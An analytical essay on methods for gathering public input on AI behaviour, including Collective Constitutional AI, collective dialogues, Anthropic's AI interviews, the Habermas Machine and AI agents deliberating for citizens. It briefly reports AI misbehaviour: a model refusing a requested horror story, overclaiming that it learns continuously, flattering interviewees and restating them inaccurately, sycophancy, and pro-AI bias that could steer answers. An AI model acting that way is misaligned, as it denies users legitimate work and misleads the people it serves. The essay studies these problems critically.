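The last two rows are Elo scores, which are calculated from head-to-head contests, as in chess. The gap in helpfulness was well within the margin of error. The gap in harmlessness was just statistically significant in the 2024 paper, although the 2023 blog post had reported no significant difference. Even so, that gap is small. A difference of 22 points means that raters would prefer the model trained on Anthropic's list about 53% of the time.

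The models differed most clearly in social bias, which was tested by asking questions without enough information to answer them and checking whether the model fell back on stereotypes. The model trained on the public's list was less biased in all nine categories, including age, religion and disability. The list's principles on accessibility may explain the especially large improvement on disability. But only one model was trained on each list, so it is hard to separate the effect of the public's ideas from the effect of their wording or of the list having 75 principles rather than 58.

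Training on the public's principles did not make the model's political opinions more like the public's. Both models gave answers closer to those of liberals than of conservatives, and the one trained on the public's list was two to three percentage points less similar than the other to every political group. Huang and colleagues think it declined to give opinions more often because its list stressed impartiality. If so, it was less similar because it was doing roughly what participants had asked for.

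Individual responses show that a popular principle can have unintended effects. When asked for a very scary story about death, the model trained on the public's list refused, apparently because of the principle that it should choose the least scary response. Participants who supported that principle were probably thinking of threatening chatbots, not horror fiction. Another principle favoured responses that indicated learning from mistakes. When asked whether it could learn new things, the same model replied that it was continuously learning and improving, while the model trained on Anthropic's list correctly said that it did not change with new information. The model trained on the public's list did better on the moon landings, explaining that they were real, while the other declined to take a view.

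Huang and colleagues suggest showing participants examples of a model's behaviour so they can connect a principle to its consequences. Someone who had seen the model refuse to write the horror story might have rewritten the "least scary" principle or voted against it.

### How Anthropic wrote its 2026 constitution

Anthropic took a different approach to the constitution it published in January 2026. Amanda Askell was the main author, Joe Carlsmith wrote significant parts of many sections, and several Claude models also contributed. ITPro's *What Anthropic's constitution changes mean for the future of Claude* reports that outside experts in fields such as law, psychology and philosophy helped. Willison (2026) counted 15 external names in the acknowledgements, including two Catholic clergy. 15 invited experts can't establish what the public wants, though they may well have improved the text.

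The new format would also make it harder to use a list of popular statements. Anthropic now prefers to explain its reasons to the model, because it believes that training on a narrow rule can have broad side effects. Its example is a rule to always recommend professional help when a user discusses emotional topics. A model trained to follow this rule even when it doesn't help the user might conclude that it cares more about protecting itself than about the user.

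Many of the public's 75 principles are short rules of this kind, and a vote for one doesn't show why the participant supports it. Someone who agrees that a chatbot should not lead people on may be worried about deception, dependency or wasted money. In a constitution that gives reasons for its rules, each worry would call for a different paragraph. A future exercise could ask participants to write and vote on reasons as well as rules.

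### Choosing between pairs

Polis is a wiki survey, in which participants supply some of the items that others judge. In All Our Ideas, another wiki survey tool, participants see two statements and choose the one they prefer. Anthropic debated using All Our Ideas for Collective Constitutional AI and built a prototype, but abandoned it at the last minute.

The Collective Intelligence Project used All Our Ideas for a consultation in June 2023, and OpenAI agreed to consider and respond to the results. According to the project's *AI Risk Prioritization*, a demographically representative sample of 1,000 Americans wrote and ranked endings to a sentence about what they wanted to ensure, which began "When it comes to making AI safe for the public". The top-ranked ending was about avoiding overreliance on systems that people, including researchers, don't fully understand. Misuse was the highest-ranked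 category of risk, but good governance ranked above any single risk. Concerns about overbearing regulation came last.

Choosing between two statements makes people set priorities, while agreeing or disagreeing with each one separately does not. In Polis, someone can support both adult freedom and protection from dependency, but in All Our Ideas they can be asked which matters more. Small and colleagues accept that All Our Ideas is better than Polis at ranking ideas that people broadly support but would order differently.

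But a ranking of statements, like a ranking of a chatbot's replies, shows only their order, not how much support each one has. One statement has to come last even if everyone supports all of them. The order also depends on which statements are compared. One purpose of good governance is to prevent misuse, so it is unclear what OpenAI should do differently because one ranked higher than the other.

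The opening words probably influenced the result as well. People completing a sentence about making AI safe have little reason to mention the downsides of regulation. If the sentence had begun "When it comes to making AI useful", worries about overregulation might have ranked higher. The Collective Intelligence Project may be right to conclude that people categorically reject a "Wild West" approach to AI, but a survey only about safety can't show how much usefulness they would give up for safety.

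Six participants later discussed their concerns with OpenAI at a roundtable. They worried, among other things, that overreliance could weaken critical thinking, and they wanted clearer information about how AI systems work. OpenAI heard some of the reasons missing from the rankings, but from too few people to show how common those reasons were.

### Collective dialogues and a vote on the final text

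*Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (Konya, Schirch and colleagues, 2023) had participants vote on the finished rules, which the Polis and All Our Ideas exercises did not. With support from an OpenAI programme, the researchers developed guidelines for how AI assistants should handle medical advice, vaccine information, and wars and conflicts. Each set of guidelines took about two weeks and involved more than 1,500 Americans, with recruitment costing around $10,000.

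They used collective dialogues, text discussions in which a moderator poses open questions and participants write answers and then judge one another's. Konya works for Remesh, the company that runs the platform. Each set of guidelines went through five stages:

1. Between 200 and 300 people read about the subject, discussed it and suggested what an AI assistant should do.
2. Software picked out the answers with broad support, and GPT-4 turned them into 30 to 40 draft clauses. The organisers kept between seven and 15.
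3. Experts suggested corrections and additions.
4. Another representative group reviewed the draft and gave reasons for and against it.
5. About 1,000 people read the final text with some of those reasons, then voted on each clause and on the whole.

No participant could judge every answer, so a statistical model predicted how each would have voted on the rest. To find answers with broad support, the researchers used bridging-based ranking, which rewards agreement across groups that often differ, as Polis's consensus score does. They scored each answer by its lowest level of agreement in any demographic group, such as women, Republicans or people over a certain age. This is easier to explain than a product of the groups' agreement levels, and adding more groups doesn't automatically lower every score.

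However, grouping people by demographics can hide a disagreement that Polis would reveal. In the earlier example, statement A had 95% support in one opinion group and 10% in the other. If both opinion groups had the same mix of ages, sexes and parties, about 74% of every demographic group would support A and about 66% would support B. The researchers' method would then choose A, which Polis ranked far below B. A developer using either method should check that it has not missed a divided minority.

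In the final votes, overall support was 75% for the guidelines on medical advice, 78% for those on vaccines and 81% for those on wars and conflicts. Support was at least 70% in every demographic group that the researchers reported, and at least 72% of Democrats, of Republicans and of independents supported each set. Because the participants had read the actual text, including changes by experts, their votes give a developer much better evidence than a researcher's inference about what people would accept.

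Some clauses were also specific enough to use, such as one directing the assistant to prefer medical journals where they contradict information from pharmaceutical companies. After doctors objected that an earlier draft didn't define trusted sources, the guidelines on medical advice ranked them, with medical societies' guidelines at the top and doctors' opinions at the bottom. Members of the public could vote on that ranking even though few of them could have written it.

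Still, people voted for or against a single package and could not compare it with an alternative. Support for individual clauses ranged from 63% to 95%, so less popular clauses may have been approved because they were packaged with popular ones. Support for the guidelines rose after participants went through them clause by clause. Konya and colleagues regard this as a sign of deliberation, but without a control group it could also reflect familiarity, or a wish to be consistent after approving most of the clauses. The organisers also had considerable influence, since they chose the clauses and found the experts through their own contacts.

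Like Polis, the method has trouble with subjects people disagree on. The researchers acknowledge that it can't directly handle cases where someone must decide without a consensus. They suggest simply counting approvals in those cases, which would bring back majority rule where the minority objects most.

The Collective Intelligence Project has since taken collective dialogues abroad with its Global Dialogues, which began in 2024 and are repeated rounds on AI with roughly 1,000 people from dozens of countries. This addresses one of the main limits of Collective Constitutional AI, which included only Americans, and repeating a question lets the organisers track changes in opinion. But participants have to be online and comfortable with the technology, which excludes more people in some countries than in others. The national samples are also small. If 1,000 people were spread evenly across 50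 countries, each country would have 20 participants, and an even split among them would have a margin of error of about ±22 percentage points. A developer could use such a round to find out whether a rule on romantic chatbots has support across many cultures, but not whether Kenyans and Brazilians want different rules.

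## AI systems as interviewers, mediators and representatives

In the collective dialogues on medical advice, GPT-4 drafted the clauses, but people supplied the opinions behind them and voted on the final text. AI systems can take over more of the citizen's role. An AI interviewer only asks the questions, while an AI summariser affects which of people's points officials read. An AI mediator writes a position for a group to accept or reject, and an AI representative argues and compromises on someone's behalf. As AI systems do more of the work, people need to spend less time, but it becomes harder to be sure that the result is what they think.

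### Interviews with 80,508 Claude users

In December 2025 Anthropic invited Claude users to a 10-to-15-minute conversation with an AI interviewer about what they wanted from AI. According to Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, 80,508 people in 159 countries took part in 70 languages within a week. A human interviewer holding 32 such conversations a day would need about 2,500 working days to interview as many people.

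Claude conducted the interviews through Anthropic Interviewer, a tool that Anthropic (2025) had first tested on 1,250 professionals. Researchers set a study's goals, Claude drafts an interview guide, and the researchers revise it. Claude then interviews each participant, choosing follow-up questions based on their answers, and helps analyse the transcripts.

Claude asked everyone a few set questions: what they would have AI do for them if they could wave a magic wand, whether AI had ever taken a step towards that, and how its development might go against what they valued. Follow-up questions often brought out a different answer. Many people first talked about productivity, but when Claude asked what that would make possible, they said they wanted more time with their families. A survey that listed "productivity" as an option would have recorded only the first answer.

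One participant published the whole conversation in a blog post, *anthropic research subject #80,508*. At the end, Claude asked whether it had missed anything, and the participant described a stressful period in which a chatbot had encouraged them to keep spiralling. None of the set questions mentioned mental health. People can also raise such things in a comment letter, but a letter doesn't allow for follow-up questions. Here, Claude asked what a better chatbot would have done.

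Claude also praised almost every answer, calling one "beautifully articulated". It described the writer's bad few days as "losing your sense of self", which the writer had not said. A good human interviewer tries to avoid both, because praise encourages similar answers and a restatement can attribute to people something they didn't mean.

Rogers and Carlsen (2026), in *Can AI interview?*, randomly assigned 41 university students to text chats with either an AI or a human interviewer. In about the same time, the AI asked more than twice as many questions as the human interviewers and got roughly 65% more text in reply. Only students in the AI group skipped questions. The sample is small, and longer answers aren't necessarily more honest or better considered.

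### What the interviews can and can't establish

Claude also sorted the answers. It recorded one main hope for each person but every concern they raised, an average of 2.3. The table lists the five most common hopes and concerns.

| Main hope | Share | Concern | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing better work | 18.8% | Unreliable AI | 26.7% |
| Personal growth and wellbeing | 13.7% | Jobs and the economy | 22.3% |
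| Help with managing daily life | 13.5% | Loss of human autonomy | 21.9% |
| More free time | 11.1% | Loss of thinking skills | 16.3% |
| Financial independence | 9.7% | Weak governance | 14.7% |

These percentages reflect what people happened to mention. Only about 3% raised harm to children and other vulnerable groups, though surely many others mind it too. In Anthropic's representative survey of Americans, 64% were worried about jobs, compared with 22% here. Part of that gap must exist because the survey asked everyone directly about jobs instead of waiting for them to raise the subject. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026), a later analysis of the same interviews, acknowledges the problem and recommends checking its findings with structured surveys. Claude also inferred many participants' occupations from passing remarks, and some of those guesses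 may be wrong.

The interviews are more useful for learning how one person's hopes and fears are related. About 16% of participants mentioned emotional support as a benefit of AI, 12% mentioned emotional dependence as a harm, and 22% mentioned at least one. So about 6% mentioned both, three times the share expected if the two were unrelated (0.16 × 0.12 ≈ 2%). More than a third of the people who valued the support also mentioned dependence, so a developer who assumes that attached users don't understand the risk would be wrong about many of them.

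Claude asked about hopes first, then about what would go against them, which may have led people to connect the two. Anthropic replies that question order can't be the whole explanation, because the link was much weaker for other pairs, such as economic gains and job loss. That seems right, though the order could still have strengthened the link.

The participants disagreed about what Claude should do differently. About 12% complained that AI was too restricted, and 11% that it was too permissive or agreeable. Among the people whose main hope was personal growth and wellbeing, 5% wanted a romantic connection with AI. That is roughly 550 people, or 0.7% of everyone interviewed. Many people would allow others to have a romantic chatbot without wanting one themselves, so this figure isn't an estimate of support for them. But a developer could learn a lot from those 550 conversations about why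 some people want one.

The study was large, but its participants were not a sample of the public. Anthropic invited people who had held a Claude account for at least two weeks, and those who accepted were active users who had found some value in AI. People who refuse to use chatbots, or gave them up after a bad experience, had little chance of taking part. Nearly half of the participants lived in North America or Western Europe, and only about 2,000 of the 80,508 lived in sub-Saharan Africa. The finding that 67% viewed AI positively therefore applies only to the Claude users who agreed to an interview.

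Fulay, Ravi and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Collective Decisions*, used AI interviews to help participants understand one another. An AI interviewer spoke to people for 45 minutes about their lives and their views on issues such as the minimum wage. Some participants then explored a map of other people's predicted positions, with recordings of them describing their experiences. All 181 people in the randomised experiment faced decisions that went against their stated preferences. Those who used the map considered the process more legitimate and understood other people's views better. This could help officials when their decisions go against some people's wishes. But moving stories could also make an unfair decision easier to accept, so making people feel that a process is legitimate doesn't replace counting their views properly.

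### Summaries that lose minority views

Officials can use language models to condense comments in two main ways. They can have a model label each comment with its themes and then count the labels, much as Anthropic did with its interviews. Or they can give the model all the comments and ask for a summary. Labels take more work to set up and longer to read than a summary, but they are easier to check because staff can trace each theme back to the comments behind it.

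*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) reports a large test of such summaries. Researchers collected opinions from 300 Americans on each of ten questions, 3,000 in all, and had language models summarise them. Another 4,500 people wrote their own opinions and rated a summary, including how well it represented their views. The researchers trained a small model on these ratings and used it to score summaries from 18 language models.

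Scores rose as the models received more opinions, up to about 100, and then levelled off. The researchers attribute this to the models' failure to use larger sets, though the limited space in a short summary could also explain it. In either case, an agency that gives a model 10,000 comments and asks for one page shouldn't assume that the last 9,900 made much difference.

To test how the summaries treated minority views, the researchers collected 1,000 new opinions on tariffs and 1,000 on how AI had changed people's lives. They asked participants whether they thought their view differed from most Americans'. The summaries represented people who said yes less well than everyone else, by up to 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on AI, on a scale from 0 to 1. When software picked out the most unusual opinions instead, the average gaps were 0.03 and 0.04. Randomly chosen groups of the same size differed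 from the rest by only 0.001 to 0.002.

The gap of 0.08 is small, but so were the differences between models. Holding a minority view on tariffs could matter about as much as having the worst model write the summary instead of the best.

The two ways of finding minorities picked out mostly different people, with an overlap of less than 10%. One person who felt alone in talking to AI about post-traumatic stress had raised a common theme. Another used AI for something unusual, help with fermenting kombucha, but didn't claim to be in a minority. An official who promises to protect minority views has to decide whether that means people who feel unheard or ideas that few others have suggested.

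The scoring model agreed only moderately with human raters, with a correlation of about 0.48, and may itself be worse at recognising unusual opinions. All 18 language models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better. General-purpose models were even poorer judges of the summaries, with correlations below 0.4 with human ratings, so having a second chatbot check the first one's summary would have been weak protection.

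A summary should give less space to a view that one person in a hundred holds, but comment periods are most valuable for rare contributions, such as an engineer's letter about an error that nobody else has spotted. An agency could use a summary for the common themes and search separately for factual claims that appear only once or twice. It could also add a few invented comments making a distinctive point to a copy of the file, then check whether the summary includes that point.

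### The Habermas Machine

An AI mediator goes further than a summariser because it tries to write something the group can agree on. Researchers at Google DeepMind introduced the best-known one in 2024. They called it the Habermas Machine, after Jürgen Habermas, a philosopher who studied how people reach agreement through discussion. It works as follows:

1. Up to five people each write a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
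2. A language model drafts a number of possible group statements.
3. A second model predicts, from each person's opinion, how that person would rank the drafts.
4. Software combines the predicted rankings as if they were votes in an election. The group sees the leading drafts and ranks them for real.
5. Members write critiques of the winning statement, the system drafts revised versions, and the group votes again.

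The whole process takes about 15 minutes per question. The simulated election in steps 3 and 4 uses a method under which a draft that beats every other draft head to head always wins. Suppose five people discuss romantic chatbots, and the system considers three drafts:

- A: Adults may have a romantic chatbot, but teenagers may not.
- B: Nobody may have a romantic chatbot.
- C: Companies should take great care with romantic chatbots.

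| Predicted ranking | People |
|---|---|
| A, then C, then B | 2 |
| B, then C, then A | 2 |
| C, then A, then B | 1 |

C beats A and B by three votes to two each, even though only one person likes it best. The mediator's job is to find such a compromise, but a developer can do very little with C. Members can try to fix this in their critiques by complaining that C avoids the question of whether adults may have such a chatbot at all.

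In the 2024 experiments, the AI's statements won modestly more approval than those of human mediators. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) puts the share of participants who preferred the AI's statements at more than 56%. The Habermas Machine took only seconds, compared with several minutes for the human mediators. Groups were also less divided afterwards. The first statements reflected majority and minority views roughly in proportion, and the revised ones gave the minority extra weight, perhaps because dissenters had more to criticise. The researchers found similar results with a representative sample of people in the UK.

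Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, reviewed what would have to happen before governments could rely on such a system. Several of them had helped to build it, but they acknowledge its problems. The model that predicts people's rankings may do worse for those who write in non-standard English or struggle to explain themselves. Participants might exaggerate their opinions to move the statement closer to their own view. In a large group, a system that seeks the widest approval could produce a short, bland statement. Nobody can easily check whether a statement drawn from 1,000 opinions includes some that the AI made up.

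Their most promising answer is to work in stages. A thousand residents could sit at 100 virtual tables of ten, with the AI finding common ground first at each table, then among groups of ten tables, and finally among those groups. People could read their own table's statement and judge whether it was fair. However, a view held by 100 residents could disappear at the first stage. If those residents were spread evenly, each table would have only one of them, and every table's statement might leave the view out. Seating like-minded people together would preserve the view, but they would hear less from people who disagree.

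Some critics object to the aim of consensus. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* cites Volpe, who argues that Habermas never wanted deliberation to be designed to produce consensus, and that optimising for it may leave people less free to reason together. Participants in the 2024 experiments spoke only to the machine, never to one another. Tessler and colleagues think this may help people say what they really believe, but concede that it gives them little chance to build trust or empathy. The same technology could write a precise account of a disagreement, which would often be more useful than a statement everyone can accept on a subject like romantic chatbots, where the company may have to choose between two groups of users.

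### Agents that argue on a person's behalf

*Habermolt* (2026) argues for AI representatives that deliberate on participants' behalf, because even with an AI mediator, people still have to read, write and return as the discussion goes on. Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) tested the idea with 746 Americans in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*. They use "pluralistic agents" to mean AI agents that each represent one person.

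Participants divided a budget among four priorities in AI safety. For privacy, the priorities included limits on government surveillance and personal ownership of data. Each person tried three processes in random order, each on a different subject:

- In direct discussion, they argued their own case in a discussion with four AI agents, which played invented people.
- With pluralistic agents, an AI agent interviewed them and then took their place in the discussion.
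- With a single AI, one model interviewed them and wrote the budget by itself, using their answers and four invented interviews.

On a scale from 1 to 10, participants rated direct discussion 7.6 on average, pluralistic agents 6.9 and the single AI 6.1. Anthis and colleagues report that the pluralistic agents closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single AI and direct discussion, and 82% of the gap in fairness. The 68% is based on one of three satisfaction measures, and their results allow the same calculation for the other two. The table gives each advantage over the single AI in standard deviations.

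| Measure | Agents' advantage | Direct discussion's advantage | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness questionnaire | 0.25 | 0.30 | 82% |
| Satisfaction questionnaire | 0.26 | 0.38 | 68% |
| Comparison of all three at the end | 0.33 | 0.57 | 58% |
| Satisfaction ratings during the process | 0.08 | 0.20 | 40% |

People clearly preferred having an agent to leaving everything to one model, but how close the agents came to direct discussion depends on the question. Direct discussion was also a weak stand-in for human deliberation, since each person talked only with AIs, and one participant found it hard to keep up with them. When the researchers asked people to compare agents with a discussion among humans, which they hadn't tried, they split evenly.

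Participants generally agreed that their agents had represented them accurately, but one felt their agent had been "steamrolled", and another felt they'd had no agency despite the interview. People's own budgets shifted by an average of 13.9 percentage points when agents spoke for them and 15.4 when they spoke for themselves, so they apparently learned something from both. But they were following the discussion, because they had to rate it while it was under way. Someone with agents in 50 discussions at once would not be following them, and the agents could reach compromises for reasons that person had never heard.

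This matters most when agents discuss confidential information that a company or government can't show the public, a use that Anthis and colleagues recommend. An agent might well make a sensible choice based on that information. But the person it represents can't examine the information, so the company or government would struggle to cite the choice as that person's considered judgment.

To find out what gives an agent influence, the researchers also ran 5,947 discussions in which language models played both the citizens and their agents. They measured how close each citizen's preferred budget was to the final one:

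similarity = 100 − ½ × (sum of the differences between the two budgets)

If a citizen wants to split the money 40, 30, 20 and 10 across four priorities, and the group settles on 25 for each, the differences are 15, 5, 5 and 15. Half their sum is 20, so the similarity is 80. Someone with ordinary preferences would score well even if their agent said nothing. The researchers therefore assigned the agents' instructions at random, so that any consistent difference in scores came from the instructions.

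Agents had more influence when they were told to write longer messages or be less cooperative, and when they spoke later. Stating a preference in numbers also helped, and stating it honestly worked better than exaggerating it. Whether an agent used logic or personal stories made no clear difference. Influence also varied with the underlying model. Agents running on Claude Opus 5 had more influence than those on four rival models, and agents running on Mistral Large had less.

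The citizens were simulated, but the results suggest how a real system could go wrong. Two people with the same opinion could end up with unequal influence because one knew to ask for a stubborn, talkative agent or could pay for a better model. About 80% of the human participants were moderately or extremely worried about this kind of manipulation. The organiser could give everyone the same model, limit message length and vary the speaking order.

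The opposite danger is that agents agree too readily. In an earlier set of 1,000 simulated discussions, agents wrote rules for governing swarms of AI agents, and every discussion ended at the earliest possible round because the agents already agreed. The researchers switched to budgets partly to force some disagreement. If real citizens' agents agreed that quickly on whether chatbots may play romantic partners, they would most likely have stopped representing the people who disagree.

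### Chatbot conversations compared with deliberative polls

A chatbot that interviews or briefs people may change their minds. That isn't always bad, since deliberative polls are designed to do the same. Hewitt, Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *DeliberationBench*, asked whether chatbots shift people's views in the same direction as deliberation. They recruited 4,088 Americans and took 65 proposals from four earlier deliberative polls, including the American part of Meta's 2023 forum on chatbots. About three-quarters of the participants discussed some of the proposals with one of six language models, for ten minutes on average. The control group talked to a chatbot about travel instead.

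About 44% of those who discussed the proposals said the conversation had changed their views. Proposals that had gained support in the deliberative polls also tended to gain it in the chatbot conversations, but the control group showed no such pattern. So something about discussing the subject, rather than merely using a chatbot, moved people in broadly the same direction as deliberation had.

However, the chatbot conversations did not bring Democrats and Republicans closer together. The average gap between them was essentially unchanged, whereas in the original polls it shrank by 0.31 points on a scale from 0 to 10. Hewitt and colleagues suspect sycophancy, because a chatbot may go along with an opinion that a stranger from the other party would challenge, but they didn't test this explanation.

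One weakness of the benchmark is that it uses the change in participants' opinions over each deliberative poll without subtracting the change among people who never deliberated. In the American part of Meta's forum, the two groups' changes were statistically indistinguishable on most questions. A chatbot can't be said to match the effect of deliberation on a proposal if nobody has reliably measured such an effect.

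### When an AI asks about AI

An AI that changes someone's answer by telling them a relevant fact isn't steering them. A reasonable test for steering is whether the answer depends on who built or instructed the AI, in a way the person would object to if they knew. Hewitt and colleagues single out chatbots that move people away from the results of deliberation in a direction that benefits the chatbots' developer as a warning sign.

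A chatbot discussing AI could shift opinion in the same direction as deliberation and still be unfair. Participants in Meta's forum became more positive about AI, so a chatbot that made people fonder of AI would appear to match the effect of deliberation. Comparing different companies' models may not help either. Hewitt and colleagues found no reliable differences in how the six models moved opinion, which could mean that all of them are fair or that all of them lean the same way.

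Some evidence suggests that language models share a leaning towards AI. Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026), in *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, asked models for advice on investments, studies, careers and start-ups. Most of the lists of recommendations included AI, usually in first place. When the researchers changed only a job's title to one related to AI, the models' salary estimates rose by about 10%. These findings are a good reason to check whether models accurately report what people say about AI in interviews, though they don't show that models would misreport it.

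Anthropic, which sells Claude, had Claude draft the interview guide, hold the conversations and sort the answers in its study. Its researchers supervised the work, but the magic-wand question was still worded as if people wanted AI to do something for them. Someone who wanted AI to leave them alone would have had to reject the question. Participants' approval isn't much of a safeguard. In the earlier test with 1,250 professionals, 97% felt the conversation had captured their thoughts well, but people may also say that of an interviewer who flatters them.

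An organiser could run better checks by assigning some participants at random to a human interviewer, and by having outsiders sort a sample of the transcripts without seeing the AI's labels. Anthropic published the professionals' transcripts, so outsiders can do the second check for that study. The organiser could also ask a random half of participants about their worries before their hopes. If support for romantic chatbots were ten points higher among people interviewed by an AI companion company's chatbot than among those interviewed by a person, the company should not cite the higher figure.

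## Whether planned methods give a clearer mandate

Supporters of planned elicitation include the academics who developed its methods and staff at companies that have used them. Put together, their reasons amount to this argument:

1. Officials and developers have a clear mandate only if they know whose view they are citing, and if that view settles conflicts between goods, is specific enough to act on and would survive other wording or more information.
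2. People who send open feedback select themselves, so nobody can present their views as the public's.
3. An organiser who recruits a representative sample can present its views as the public's.
4. Most people have not thought much about how AI should behave. Balanced information and discussion turn their first reactions into considered judgments.
5. Fixed questions and a fixed counting rule turn those judgments into a result that a decision-maker can act on.
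6. Planned elicitation therefore gives a clearer mandate than open feedback.

Few supporters spell out every step. James Fishkin, who invented the deliberative poll, and the companies that work with his lab rely mostly on steps 3 and 4. *Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum Invites Public to Weigh In*, the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's announcement of the 2025 forum on AI agents, contrasts considered feedback with "a knee-jerk reaction". In it, Rob Sherman, a vice-president at Meta, praises the "considered feedback" his company gets from such forums. The lab also promised companies that their products would fit the market better, which is a good reason to consult customers but has little to do with a mandate.

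In *Toward Representative AI Governance*, Rose (2026) draws on his time at Meta. He wants the public to define values and priorities, and experts to work out the technical details. This division depends heavily on step 5, because experts can only carry out priorities that people have ranked.

The evidence is strongest for step 2 and weakest for step 5.

### How the methods do on the four tests

The assessments in the table are based on how organisers have used each method so far, mostly to ask about AI. An organiser could improve on several of the weak ones.

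| Method | Whose view is it? | Does it settle conflicts? | Is it specific? | Would it come back the same? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comment period | Weak for the public, good for groups that identify themselves | Sometimes, where people give reasons | High in expert letters, low in most short ones | Doubtful, since a campaign can change the totals |
| User ratings | Weak: only users who click | No | High for one reply, but gives no rule | Weak: a first reaction |
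| Opinion survey | Fairly good, depending on the panel | Only if a question forces a choice | Usually low | Weak where wording matters |
| Survey with a briefing | Fairly good | Partly: people see arguments on both sides | Fairly high | Better: people have met some objections |
| Ranking task | Weak in OpenAI's study | Yes, within one conversation | High for a reply, uncertain for a rule | Little tested |
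| Deliberative poll | Fairly good, among people willing to attend | Only if a question forces a choice | Varies by question | Better: people have met objections and questioned experts |
| Citizens' assembly | Known, but too few to measure public opinion | Sometimes, when members have to agree on a text | Varies by recommendation | Unknown without a second assembly |
| Statement-voting | Depends on recruitment | Rarely: people can agree with both sides | Varies by statement | Doubtful: scores depend on the number of groups |
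| Collective dialogue with a final vote | Fairly good | Partly: people accept or reject a package | High: people vote on the text itself | Partly tested |
| AI interviews | Weak in Anthropic's study of Claude users | Sometimes, through follow-up questions | Usually low | Little tested |

Planning helps most reliably with the first test. Results on the second and third vary as much within a method as between methods. In Meta's 2023 forum, the same people over the same weekend gave a usable answer about saved conversations but overlapping, hard-to-use answers about romance. They had the same briefing and moderator, so the difference came from the subjects and the questions.

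### What each part of a plan contributes

A planned exercise combines several things that an organiser could use separately.

Sampling establishes only whose views a survey represents. Anthropic's survey of 52,000 Americans was very precise, but a developer still couldn't tell from it what a chatbot should say to a lonely user.

Information matters mainly for the fourth test, because someone who has already heard the main objections is less likely to change their mind when an opponent raises them. The effect of discussion is harder to isolate, because deliberative polls combine discussion with a briefing and answers from experts. The chatbot conversations studied by Hewitt and colleagues moved opinion in broadly the same direction as deliberative polls, but did not bring Democrats and Republicans closer together. Perhaps information accounts for much of the change in opinion, and meeting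 opponents brings the two sides closer. This is only a guess, because the participants and dates also differed.

Counting rules can change the result without changing anyone's opinion. In Snohomish County, a proposal on jobs failed to meet the threshold even though most members supported it. Counting also matters a great deal in AI mediation. Tessler and colleagues found that the Habermas Machine's simulated election contributed more than any other part, including the drafting, to producing statements that groups endorsed.

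The form of the question helps most in meeting the second and third tests, and it doesn't require a random sample or a weekend of discussion. For example, an agency could improve an ordinary comment period by asking everyone who wants to ban romantic chatbots what should happen to adults who already rely on one.

### The same question asked both ways

The best way to test the argument would be to put the same question to the public through both an open consultation and a planned method, then compare the answers. Researchers have rarely done this, and nobody appears to have published such a comparison on AI. Rowe and colleagues (2008), in *Analysis of a normative framework*, complained that organisers seldom evaluate public engagement, and that the evidence is generally poor when they do.

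The clearest comparison concerns genetically modified (GM) crops. In the summer of 2003, Britain held a public debate called GM Nation?, with open meetings and a questionnaire that anyone could fill in. Soon afterwards, Pidgeon, Poortinga and colleagues asked a representative sample of 1,363 people equivalent questions, and reported the results in *Using surveys in public participation processes for risk decision-making* (2005).

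*Most Britons oppose GM crops*, carried by the anti-GM campaign site GMWatch, reports that organisers received 36,557 forms. On these, 54% of people said they never wanted GM crops grown in the UK, and 2% found the crops acceptable in any circumstances. In the representative survey, 36% opposed GM, 13% supported it and 39% were undecided, according to GMWatch's *Debates on GM criticised*. The 54% and 36% figures may not come from identically worded questions. If they did, opponents were about twice as likely as everyone else to send in a form.

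The people who filled in forms were right that the public was worried. FoodNavigator's *British opposition to GM over-estimated, claims report* (2004) reports that 85% of the representative sample thought too little was known about long-term health effects to make a decision, and 79% wanted regulators separate from government. But 56% thought GM crops could help people in developing countries. Pidgeon, who directed the evaluation, concluded that the survey broadly matched several of the debate's main findings, but that outright opposition was probably lower than many of those findings suggested.

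This is a problem for the argument that planning gives a clearer mandate. An official who relied on the forms would have seen a majority saying that GM crops should never be grown. The survey was a better guide to public opinion, but it found no majority for or against the technology. Pidgeon and colleagues describe opinion as fragmented, with much ambivalence alongside outright opposition. The survey did find support for waiting and for independent regulation, but on the main question it left officials without a mandate they might otherwise have thought they had.

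A Dutch exercise in 2020 is a cleaner comparison in one respect, because everyone did the same task. The government was deciding how to relax its first COVID-19 lockdown. Participants saw eight options, with the estimated effects of each on the health system and society, and recommended which to choose. TU Delft, the technical university that ran the exercise, gave the task to a representative sample of 3,470 people. It also opened the task to everyone, and more than 26,000 people took part within six days. Any large difference between the two groups' answers would most likely come from who took part.

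*Public participation in crisis policymaking* (Mouter, Hernandez and Itten, 2021) used the choices to estimate how people weighed one harm against another. Participants valued preventing 100 deaths among people under 70 as much as preventing 168 deaths among people over 70. They wanted to relax the rules, but not so far that hospitals became badly overloaded. They also disliked exemptions for particular groups, which they thought would divide people. Few surveys on AI have produced trade-offs this precise, and participants only had to consider options together with their consequences, not discuss them with one another. Dutch researchers later ran a similar exercise on climate policy. According to Utrecht University's *Researchers invite all inhabitants of the Netherlands to contribute to climate policy*, a representative panel completed it before the researchers opened it to everyone.

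An AI company could run this comparison cheaply. OpenAI could make the feedback link in the Model Spec open one of its ranking tasks, give the same task to a recruited sample, and publish both sets of rankings.

### Organisers choose the questions

Participants can only answer what organisers ask, so a result may be clear because the organisers left out the difficult options. A company that asks how often a chatbot partner should disclose that it is a machine will probably get a usable answer, but it may never learn that half the participants didn't want it to sell the product.

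DemocracyNext's *Public deliberation can’t be an afterthought in AI governance* reports a speech in which Claudia Chwalisz welcomed the experiments at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, but objected that the companies keep control of the agenda and don't have to follow the results. She asked whether deliberation commissioned by the organisations it is meant to govern can ever be real oversight or is just a sophisticated way to seek legitimacy.

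Organisers usually reply that independent experts vet the material. Vetting helps make a briefing fair, but experts with opposing views can still agree to leave something out. Democracy Journal's *Can We Deliberate, Please?* describes a deliberative poll on reforms to American democracy, for which Fishkin and his colleagues had liberal and conservative political scientists compile the proposals. This guards against partisan bias, but a participant's favourite reform could still be missing if it appealed to none of the political scientists.

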